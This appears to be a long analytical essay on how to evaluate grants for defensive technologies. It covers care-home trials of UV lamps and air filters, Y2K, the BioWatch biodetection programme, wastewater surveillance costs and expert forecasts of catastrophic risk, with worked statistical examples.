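News reports gave conflicting accounts of the Australian trial's results. The headline of ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) said that the lights did not reduce infections, while Facilities Dive reported a modest but statistically meaningful reduction.

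Both reports are accurate because the researchers analysed their data in two ways. Their main measure, chosen in advance, compared infection rates within the cycles. There were 248 infections with the units off and 227 with them on. If the units had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in three.

The trial lasted longer than planned, and the researchers then added an analysis of the running total of infections. In that analysis, infections accumulated at 2.61 a week with the units off and 2.29 a week with them on, a 12.2% reduction. The researchers estimated the odds of a gap that large occurring by chance at about 1 in 250.

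The same infections seem unlikely to justify so much more confidence. A running total carries every past infection forward. If an outbreak happens to strike while the units are off, the "off" total stays higher for the rest of the trial, and each later week's total looks like new evidence of a difference that arose only once. The researchers' model corrected for some of this, but it still relied on the same infections. More than half of the 475 infections in the comparison also came from a single home.

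Shoubridge and colleagues argue that long-term trends matter because outbreaks occur at random and infection rates vary between cycles. That is a good reason to run a longer trial, but a weaker one for preferring an unplanned analysis.

Hay and colleagues were more cautious about two favourable results of their own. Residents of the English homes who had filters only in the communal rooms spent 51% fewer days with fever, delirium or physical decline than similar residents elsewhere, and 43% fewer days on antibiotics. Both differences were statistically significant, and the team had planned to measure them, but it had tested so many outcomes that it dismissed both as probable false positives. If researchers run 20 independent tests on a useless device, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. I would treat the Australian 12.2% the same way, as something to test again.

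### Too weak, switched off or beside the point?

Critics of the English trial think it tested the filters badly. In CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech each calculated that the filters provided one or two air changes an hour, whereas the CDC recommends five. Allen added that the filters might have been on only a fifth of the time, because the trial counted a filter as properly used if it was running in at least 20% of checks.

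The 20% threshold was very low, but by the other measure, the typical filter was in use on 97% of days. Hay and colleagues considered "low intervention adherence" as one of six possible explanations, though CIDRAP quotes the paper as acknowledging it. They responded that staff said the filters were usually on and in the right place.

That answer relies on what staff said, which is a weakness because no researcher visited the homes to check, and nobody metered the units or measured the air. Staff also described residents who moved the filters or tampered with them, including one who would switch off the nearest unit to save electricity.

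The low fan speed only partly explains the small estimated fall in infections. Suppose a bedroom already loses airborne virus through draughts, settling and natural decay at a rate equivalent to two air changes an hour. A running filter that adds the equivalent of 1.7 air changes an hour would cut the average amount of virus in the air by 46% (1.7/3.7), compared with 71% (5/7) for one that adds five. If infections really fell by only about 8%, then either the filters ran much less than staff reported or residents caught most of their infections in some other way. Hay and colleagues raise the second possibility.

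Particle monitors in a sample of rooms could have distinguished between these explanations. If the air was no cleaner in the homes with filters, the trial would be weak evidence of what a properly used filter can do. If it was much cleaner and residents still fell ill, stronger filters would probably be a waste of money. Hay and colleagues decided against monitors and visits because they would have added work for overstretched staff and might have changed how people used the filters.

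Both sides have a point, because they want to answer different questions. The trial is good evidence of what happens when busy staff run filters on a tolerable setting, which is what a care home manager needs to know before buying them for next winter. But a funder deciding whether to pay for a quieter, more powerful filter needs to know what clean air can achieve, and the trial can't show that. Allen's summary, that a small filter doesn't work when it is off, assumes that the filters were off, but nobody has shown that they were.

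### Infections caught somewhere else

The Australian units were only in communal areas, so they could not clean the air in a bedroom while a coughing carer helped a resident dress. Residents and staff could also walk freely between treated and untreated zones. Someone might catch a virus in an untreated zone and fall ill in a treated one, which would reduce the measured difference in infections between the two.

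Suppose, using invented figures, that care-home residents catch 40% of their infections in communal areas, that half of those come from air that has drifted across the room, and that the units work well, stopping 80% of the infections spread this way. Total infections would fall by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 16%. A trial would need more than 1,000 infections to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of that size, even if infections were independent of each other. It would need still more in practice, because residents infect one another.

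The English trial put filters in bedrooms, which should have reduced this problem, but the result was no better. However, each home had bedroom filters for at most 16 residents, and those residents still met visitors and staff at close range.

### The trial that could say most about far-UVC

*Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan for a trial in Nova Scotia with the design that the Danish study lacked. Within three care homes, the researchers randomly assigned "neighbourhoods" of 18 to 36 residents to far-UVC lamps or to identical-looking lamps that don't disinfect. Residents, staff and the people who assess illness don't know which lamps are real, so their hopes about the technology can't affect what they report. The main measure is laboratory-confirmed infections.

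The public funder invested $1.7 million in the trial in 2021, according to Hospital News' *Will UV lights installed in long-term care facilities reduce respiratory viral infections*, and Research Nova Scotia (2023) announced another $1.1 million. A copy of the registry entry on Syfrah lists 550 participants and a completion date of 1 May 2025. The entry, last updated in January 2026, shows no results.

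A nineteen-month delay is not unusual for a trial of this size and doesn't imply that the lamps failed. But the eventual result may be hard to interpret because the lamps are only in common areas, where residents spend about three to four hours a day, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*. A large drop in infections would be strong evidence for far-UVC, but a small drop could mean either that the lamps don't work or that they work well in rooms where people catch few of their infections.

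A larger trial of conventional ultraviolet units may also report soon. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a French trial with 848 devices in 12 nursing homes, due to run until April 2026. It has a crossover design like the Australian trial, but it is blinded.

### What the benefit estimates assume

Estimates of national benefits depend almost entirely on the effect that the modeller assumes. *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (Shoubridge and Rogers, 2026) estimates that ultraviolet units could prevent about 23,000 infections and 90 deaths a year in Australian care homes, based on the 12.2% reduction from the later analysis. With the 9% reduction from the main analysis, the estimate falls to about 17,000 infections. The full range of the main result runs from about 43,000 infections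 prevented to about 17,000 extra infections.

The English trial provides better data on costs. Hay and colleagues put the cost of 15 filters at about £10,275 per home over five years, including electricity and replacement parts, or £154 million for all care homes in England. Each home would therefore pay £2,055 a year, whether or not the filters prevent any infections. At the trial's infection rate, a home with 35 residents has about 36 infections each winter. The home would pay about £700 for each infection prevented if the filters prevent 8% of them, or about £230 if they prevent 25%.

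Either price could be reasonable, since some of these infections lead to hospital stays or deaths. The calculation assumes the benefit reaches all 35 residents, though 15 filters would leave many bedrooms without one. It also covers only ordinary winter infections, but some funders mainly want protection against a future pandemic.

### How to judge a grant that buys knowledge

The $5.1 million in far-UVC grants mostly paid for research, so we shouldn't expect it to have prevented many infections yet. It is fairer to judge the grants by whether the research settles a question that affects what people do next.

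Suppose a funder is considering spending $50 million on lamps for care homes. The lamps would prevent $150 million of harm if they work and nothing if they don't, and the funder thinks there is a 40% chance they work. (All these figures are invented.) Buying them now has an expected net benefit of $10 million (0.4 × 150 − 50). If a study could first show for certain whether they work, the funder would buy them only if they did, and the expected net benefit would rise to $40 million (0.4 × 100). The study is therefore worth up to $30 million, even though it would probably lead the funder not to buy the lamps.

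A research grant can therefore succeed by producing a negative result, but an inconclusive result may not be enough. If a study can't rule out anything from a 23% cut in infections to a 9% rise, as in the Australian trial, the funder might make the same decision it would have made without the study. The study would then have been of no use to that funder, however carefully the researchers did it.

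The Pretoria grant looks well chosen by this standard, because an estimate of how much light stops tuberculosis would help people design lamps and later trials. EXHALE is useful mainly for showing whether a large trial is worth running. If far-UVC can't kill viruses in the aerosols people produce, funders can save the cost of that trial, but if it can, they still need to run it. The Columbia grant was more ambitious, and a reviewer should check whether it produced the promised measurements of transmission before counting its papers.

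Other people can't use research results that stay unpublished. A funder can withhold the last part of a grant until the team posts its main result, even if that result is disappointing. It can also ask the team to present the planned analysis first, so that readers know which result to rely on if two analyses disagree.

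## Why is reduced risk so hard to observe, and what can stand in for it?

Even with hundreds of infections, the care-home trials did not show whether the devices worked. Many funders of defensive technology care most about much rarer harms, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals. A tool could halve the chance of such a disaster, and its funders might never see any difference.

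### Waiting 2,600 years

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a new tool cuts that to 0.5%. An evaluator wants to show this from the historical record alone. Assume that the evaluator knows the old rate exactly, uses the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If a bell curve describes the number of disasters well enough, the calculation is:

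**years needed = (1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.005 × 0.995))² ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 2,600**

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% standard and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. Over 2,600 years, the old rate would produce 26 disasters on average, and luck alone would rarely reduce that to 16 or fewer. The new rate would produce 13 on average, and the total would be 16 or fewer about 80% of the time. Over a shorter period, the two ranges overlap too much to tell the rates apart.

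Watching many places at once can replace watching one place for many years. If the disaster strikes each hospital independently, one year at 2,600 hospitals provides as much information as 2,600 years at one. In practice, the evaluator wouldn't know the old rate and would have to compare hospitals with and without the tool, which would take about 4,700 hospitals in each group. Watching more places doesn't help with a pandemic, which reaches nearly everywhere at once.

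A funder will probably have only about ten years of data, with no disasters. The chance of a decade without a disaster is 90.4% if the annual risk is still 1%, and 95.1% if the tool has halved it to 0.5%. An evaluator who was initially 50% confident that the tool had halved the risk should therefore be only about 51% confident after a decade without a disaster.

The decade without a disaster does count against much higher risks. If the chance of disaster were above 26% a year, ten years in a row without one would happen less than 5% of the time.

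The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. Al Mauroni, a Pentagon analyst at the time, wrote in *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* (2026) that the country may be better prepared for bioterrorism, but it isn't clear by how much.

### Was the Year 2000 repair necessary?

When prevention works, it can look like wasted effort. The best-known case is the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900, and companies and governments spent years finding and repairing them. PMI's *Reflection on Y2K* cites an official cost estimate of $8.34 billion for the US government and an estimate of $300 billion worldwide. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) put the global cost at nearly £400 billion, roughly twice that worldwide estimate at the exchange rate of the time, so even the total cost is uncertain.

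Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The economist John Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that people who had dismissed the problem thought this proved them right, while supporters of the repairs took credit for it.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from places that did little. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* points out that Russia, China and small African countries spent little and had few problems. Defenders of the repairs have several answers:

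- Poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong, according to The CFO.
- Suppliers sent their software patches all over the world, so people who had done nothing benefited too, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*.
- Programmers watched important systems through the first hours of the year and quickly fixed what failed, according to Star Tribune's *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly*.

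The first answer doesn't explain why small businesses in rich countries came through so well, since many of them had also done little to prepare. The second might, because small firms mostly ran standard software that its makers had patched. An investigator could have tested this in early 2000 by checking whether failures were more common in custom-built programs, which had no outside supplier to fix them, as they should have been if patches had protected the unprepared.

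Quiggin writes that most experts expected dire results outside the English-speaking world, and that governments warned travellers to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia. The quiet New Year showed that this forecast was wrong, but it is weak evidence of whether banks and power companies needed to repair their own systems. Fixing a few thousand critical programs could have justified most of the cost even if the last $100 billion spent achieved almost nothing.

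Before 2000, a bank could get better evidence by copying an unrepaired system, setting the copy's clock to 2000 and recording what broke. Funders of preventive repairs can do something similar today by keeping a copy of the unrepaired system and testing it later.

### When attackers go elsewhere

Y2K was a fault in computer code and could not respond to the repairs. Attackers can, and their response can make a defence look either better or worse than it is. In the table, a gang attacks 20 of 100 hospitals a year, and 30 of the hospitals then install a security program. (The numbers are invented.)

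| | Attacks on the 30 protected hospitals | Attacks on the other 70 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| After, if the gang avoids protected hospitals | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| After, if the gang can't tell which are protected | 3 | 7 | 10 |

If the gang avoids protected hospitals, those hospitals suffer attacks at a rate of 10% a year, compared with 24% for unprotected hospitals. An evaluator who compared the two groups would conclude that the program prevents more than half of attacks, although it has only moved them from one group to the other.

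If the gang can't tell which hospitals are protected, it may attack fewer hospitals in both groups. The attack rate is then 10% in each group, and the same study would show no effect from the program, even though attacks have halved.

An evaluator can avoid both mistakes by comparing whole regions, some with the program and some without, and counting attacks on every hospital in each. The regions have to be far enough apart, or different enough, that the gang doesn't move from one to another. This condition is realistic for burglars but much less so for hackers, who can attack from anywhere.

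### Missing victims

Even large benefits can be invisible when they are spread over many people. Suppose that 1% of a country's 10 million people lose money to online fraud each year, and a patch to a widely used program cuts this to 0.99%. The patch spares 1,000 people a year, none of whom will know it. To detect the change by the earlier method, a researcher would have to survey nearly 8 million people. If the program is free software, the researcher may not know who runs the patched version.

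Many attacks go unnoticed, and victims often don't report the ones they notice. A good defensive tool can make the official figures worse by helping victims notice more attacks. For example, if a group of hospitals suffers 50 intrusions a year and notices 40% of them, it records 20. A new tool reduces the intrusions to 30 but helps staff notice 80% of them, so the hospitals record 24. Recorded intrusions have risen by a fifth, although the true number has fallen by two fifths.

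Defenders also keep some of their work secret. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), a pathogen-detection project that Good Ventures supports, has written software to look for signs of genetic engineering in sewage. It hasn't released the code because the details could help someone design a virus that escapes detection. NAO acknowledges that this limits outsiders' ability to evaluate the software. A trusted expert could evaluate it privately, as with human rights grants.

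### Late results and a moving baseline

Some grants take so long to produce a result that the evaluation comes too early. In 2003, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began developing a device to detect dangerous germs in the air automatically. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) reports that DHS cancelled the purchase in April 2014. An evaluation in 2008 would have come before anyone could tell whether the project had succeeded.

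The risk can change during such a long wait. AI could hide the benefit of a pandemic tool, just as it can hide the benefit of software repairs. If AI raised the annual chance of a pandemic from 1% to 3%, a tool that halved the risk would bring it down only to 1.5%, still higher than before. If better vaccines instead cut the original 1% to 0.4%, evaluators could wrongly credit a useless tool with the drop.

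Funders respond to changes in risk, which makes the effect of their grants harder to see. Coefficient Giving wants to spend more on biosecurity, and faster, partly because it thinks AI could lower the barriers to making biological weapons. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* that DHS officials also plan "large investments" in detecting biological threats as AI changes them. If spending rises whenever risk does, comparing the two will make grants look harmful.

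A tool can also become less effective over time. Most detectors look for known organisms. DHS considers such methods insufficient now that people can design biological threats on a computer, according to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026). Even an accurate 2015 test of a detector may be a poor guide to how well that detector protects people today.

Nobody can observe what the same years would have been like without the tool, so evaluators look for substitutes.

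### Small harms in place of large ones

Evaluators can count a milder or more common event that has the same cause as the disaster. Polio is an example. *Non-detection of emerging and re-emerging pathogens in wastewater surveillance* assumes that one in 2,000 infections among unvaccinated people causes paralysis. In New York State's 2022 outbreak, tests found the virus in the sewage of several communities, but doctors found only one paralysed patient, and no other case had appeared by October 2024.

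At that rate, a campaign that prevented 1,000 infections would on average prevent half a case of paralysis. No one could detect that by counting patients, but sewage tests might detect a fall in the amount of virus. The method works for polio because researchers know roughly how often an infection leads to paralysis.

For deliberate attacks, the link between small and large harms is much weaker. Suppose criminals carry out 90% of the attacks on a country's hospitals and a hostile state carries out the rest, but criminals account for only 20% of the expected losses because the state could do far more damage. If a security program stops 60% of the criminals' attacks and 5% of the state's, the number of attacks falls by 54.5% (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 5%), but expected losses fall by only 16% (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5%). An evaluator who used the number of attacks as a proxy would overstate the benefit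 more than threefold. A count of repaired software flaws is an even less direct measure, since attackers would never have used most of them.

Ordinary influenza is a similarly imperfect stand-in for a pandemic. An air filter that reduces winter infections will probably also help against a new airborne virus, but perhaps not if that virus spreads mostly at close range.

### Drills, tests and the case of BioWatch

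Evaluators can also test a defence against a staged threat. Companies hire security experts to break into their own networks, and researchers have tested whether DNA suppliers' screening stops the orders it should stop. These tests are useful only if someone has decided what level of performance is good enough. BioWatch, the US programme for detecting a biological attack through the air, ran for years without such a standard.

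DHS installed the first BioWatch collectors in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days of the president's announcement in 2003. By 2015 there were about 600 collectors in more than 30 areas, at a cost of nearly $87 million a year. Each collector draws air through a filter, which workers take to a laboratory for testing for genetic traces of five dangerous agents. Results take 12 to 36 hours.

DHS officials told GAO that BioWatch could detect a catastrophic attack, which they defined as one that makes 10,000 people ill. GAO found no reliable evidence for this. "You can't claim it works," GAO's Timothy Persons told the Los Angeles Times for *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). In 12 years, DHS had never set performance requirements, such as the lowest concentration of anthrax that a collector must detect.

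DHS had commissioned four main tests. One covered the whole process from collector to laboratory result, but it used killed versions of only four of the five agents, in a chamber without a city's smoke, dust and weather. The others examined separate parts, such as how well a collector traps particles. None of the four examined a citywide network of collectors. Some of these limits were unavoidable, because nobody can release live anthrax over a city as a test.

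Analysts could have filled part of the gap by combining the collectors' measured sensitivity with their actual locations, then simulating attacks of various sizes to calculate how many the network would detect. But one set of studies modelled imaginary networks with every collector in the best possible place. Another, which helped DHS choose sites, used a single agent and a test from 2004, when the system was different.

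The site studies also used a score that gives more weight to attacks that infect more people. Suppose a network detects every attack that infects 100,000 people but only half of those that infect 10,000. If the simulations include equal numbers of both, the network scores 95% (105,000 ÷ 110,000), even though it misses half the attacks of the size that DHS said it could detect.

BioWatch declared 149 alarms between 2003 and 2014, none of them related to an attack. Some of the agents it tests for live naturally in soil and water, so a laboratory can correctly identify one that nobody released. The National Academies accept that such alarms can count as false positives.

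If BioWatch raised about 12 alarms a year and had a 90% chance of detecting a real attack that happened once a century, roughly one alarm in 1,400 would be real. City officials would have good reason to hesitate before handing out antibiotics. DHS has adjusted the laboratory tests to reduce false alarms, but the number of lives saved by an early warning would still depend on how quickly officials act on it.

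Exercises can test that response. Defense Daily's *DHS IG Identifies Shortcomings In DHS Bio-Threat Detection Program* reports that a government watchdog found the programme no longer routinely held large exercises.

GAO advised DHS not to upgrade BioWatch until it knew what the existing system could do, and DHS generally agreed. Sherman (2024) told Congress in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* that the programme still had about 600 collectors. DHS had begun work on a replacement in 2019 but had not shown that it was checking the technology's readiness before making key decisions. GAO's *Biodefense* raises the concern that the new sensors can mistake pollen, soil or diesel exhaust for a threat.

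In 2026, DHS offered $10 million in new awards for BioWatch, according to DHS's *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026). By May, the office that oversaw BioWatch no longer existed, and DHS had moved its staff and functions elsewhere, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026).

The government spent heavily on BioWatch for more than a decade without finding out whether it would detect an attack. In *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, Mauroni (2026) suggests one reason is that nobody wanted to take the blame for closing a system that might have caught the next attack. A performance standard would have given officials a defensible reason to close it or keep it.

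### How many people fall ill before the alarm?

Researchers who monitor sewage for new viruses have a clearer measure of success, which is the share of people already infected when the system raises an alarm. Nobody can observe this share for a pandemic that hasn't happened, but researchers can estimate it with a model.

In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues studied a method that reads the genetic material in sewage without looking for any particular organism, so in principle it can find a virus nobody has seen before. They took data from four earlier studies and estimated how many people in each area had various viruses at the time. From this they estimated what share of the genetic material would come from a virus if, say, 1% of people caught it in a week. They then calculated how much sequencing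 it would take to collect 100 fragments of the virus, and what that would cost. Open Philanthropy helped fund the study.

The table shows the estimated annual cost of detecting a virus like the one that causes Covid-19 at a single site. Each row uses data from a different earlier study.

| Source of the data | Detection before 1% have caught it | Detection before 0.01% have caught it |
|---|---|---|
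| Crits-Christoph and colleagues | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Rothman and colleagues | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Spurbeck and colleagues | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |

The highest estimate in the first column is about 80 times the lowest, even though the virus and the target are the same. Grimm and colleagues attribute the variation partly to differences in sewers and laboratory methods. A funder can't know which row applies to a new site until somebody collects samples there.

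Laboratories can cut the cost of early detection more than twentyfold by using chemical probes that pick out only the viruses on a list. But the probes may make the system worse at finding unexpected viruses, which was the main reason to use it.

NAO made a similar estimate for its genetic-engineering detector. It assumed about $1.5 million a year of sequencing and a virus that shows up in sewage as readily as the Covid-19 virus. The typical simulation raised an alarm after 0.2% of people in the monitored areas had caught the virus, but in one in ten simulations the share was 0.5% or more. If the outbreak began somewhere without monitoring, many more people would have caught the virus before the alarm. SecureBio's *What’s your theory for why the status quo tends to be wastewater?* cautions that the simulator is "only as good as its inputs", some of which are rough.

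Whether 0.2% is early enough depends on how soon people would find the virus without sewage monitoring. A reader of NAO's post compared that figure with Wuhan, where scientists identified the Covid-19 virus on 8 January 2020. Ten days later, by one estimate, 2,500 to 6,100 of the city's 11 million people had caught it, or at most 0.06%. Scientists therefore found that virus through ordinary medicine sooner than the simulated system would have. Sewage monitoring helps most when a virus spreads widely before anyone becomes noticeably ill.

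In that case, an evaluator can convert the share infected into time. If doctors would notice the virus only after 1% of people had caught it, and infections double every four days, an alarm at 0.2% comes about nine days sooner. A model of detection can't show how a government would use the extra time.

Real outbreaks provide a partial check on such models. *Detecting Mpox Cases Through Wastewater Surveillance* compared sewage tests with known cases in US counties in 2022 and 2023. When at least one person in a county was shedding the mpox virus, the tests found it on 14% of days. With 15 or more people shedding it, the figure was 48%, or 77% over a whole week. The tests looked for a known virus, so these figures don't transfer directly to a new one, but they were measured in real conditions and reflect failures that a model might leave out.

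More studies of this kind would help. *Wastewater Surveillance as an Event Detection System* (Link, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) points out that most evaluations test whether sewage data rise and fall with case numbers or help forecast them. Health officials mainly need to know whether the data reveal that an outbreak has begun.

### Asking people who forecast

When no test or model covers the whole question, a funder can ask experts to estimate the risk with and without the tool, but their estimates vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists and people with excellent forecasting records estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity before 2100. The median was 20% among the specialists and 9% among the forecasters. For human extinction, the medians were 6% and 1%. The two groups still disagreed after exchanging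 arguments for months.

Nobody can check those answers yet, and the record on related questions is mixed. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve over the next three years. Before 2000, most experts were wrong about what Y2K would do to unprepared countries. Official estimates have problems too. DHS used a national assessment of bioterrorism risk to guide BioWatch, although in 2008 the National Academies had criticized the assessment's method for estimating the chance of an attack. The 2010 version, the last full one that GAO examined, did not address all of the criticisms.

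Experts may agree more about how much a tool reduces a risk than about how large the risk is. Suppose one puts the chance of an engineered pandemic this decade at 3% without a monitoring system and 2.7% with it, while another says 0.1% and 0.09%. They disagree thirtyfold about the risk, but both think the system would cut it by a tenth. Asking each expert for both figures and comparing the reductions is therefore better than asking one group about the risk with the tool and another about the risk without it.

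Experts may still agree only because they have all read the same optimistic report. A funder can partly test their judgement by asking them to predict intermediate results, such as how many cities will join the system within two years and how many staged outbreaks it will detect. The outcomes will be known soon enough to show whose judgement deserves more weight.

### From proxies to a range

Evaluators can use these substitutes, along with user surveys and follow-up of rejected applicants, to estimate a low and a high value for each factor in the formula for risk removed.

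In this invented example, three $1 million grants are meant to reduce harm from the same future pandemic in a country of 10 million people. For sewage monitoring, coverage is the chance that the virus reaches a monitored area early enough, and efficacy is the share of harm that an early alarm would prevent. The third grant pays a small manufacturer to supply air purifiers to 2,000 people.

| Grant | Additionality | Coverage | Efficacy | Baseline risk removed |
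|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewage monitoring | 0.2–0.8 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.05–0.3 | 0.1%–12% |
| Ultraviolet lamps in schools | 0.3–0.6 | 0.05–0.2 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.15%–6% |
| Purifiers for 2,000 people | At most 1 | 0.0002 | At most 1 | At most 0.02% |

The first two ranges overlap almost completely, so the evaluator can't say which grant is better. The ranges are somewhat too wide, because all three factors are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest together. If the errors are independent and each factor's range has a 90% chance of containing the truth, the combined 90% ranges are roughly 0.3% to 4.4% for monitoring and 0.3% to 2.9% for lamps, which still overlap. But errors are often not independent, because the same optimistic expert may have supplied several of the numbers.

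Even if the purifiers worked perfectly and nobody else would have paid for them, they would remove at most a fifth as much risk as the lowest estimate for either of the other grants. If they also protected each user's family, the figure might double or triple, but it would still be below that estimate. The funder can reject this grant without knowing how likely a pandemic is, because all three grants address the same pandemic. It should reconsider if the real purpose is to develop a purifier that a larger company could make by the million, since coverage would then no longer be limited to 2,000 people.

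Comparing a pandemic grant with a cybersecurity grant is harder, because the funder also needs to know how much harm each threat would cause without the tools. Disagreements like those in the forecasting tournament would then widen the ranges further. If several funders shared the cost, they would also have to avoid each claiming credit for the whole reduction in risk.

To choose between monitoring and lamps, the funder could try to narrow the most uncertain factor. For monitoring, that is the share of harm an early alarm would prevent, for which the highest estimate is six times the lowest. The funder could test this with an exercise in which health officials receive a realistic alarm and decide what to close, whom to test and when. It would cost far less than $1 million. If the officials spend the first nine days waiting for confirmation, the true share is probably near the bottom of the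 range.
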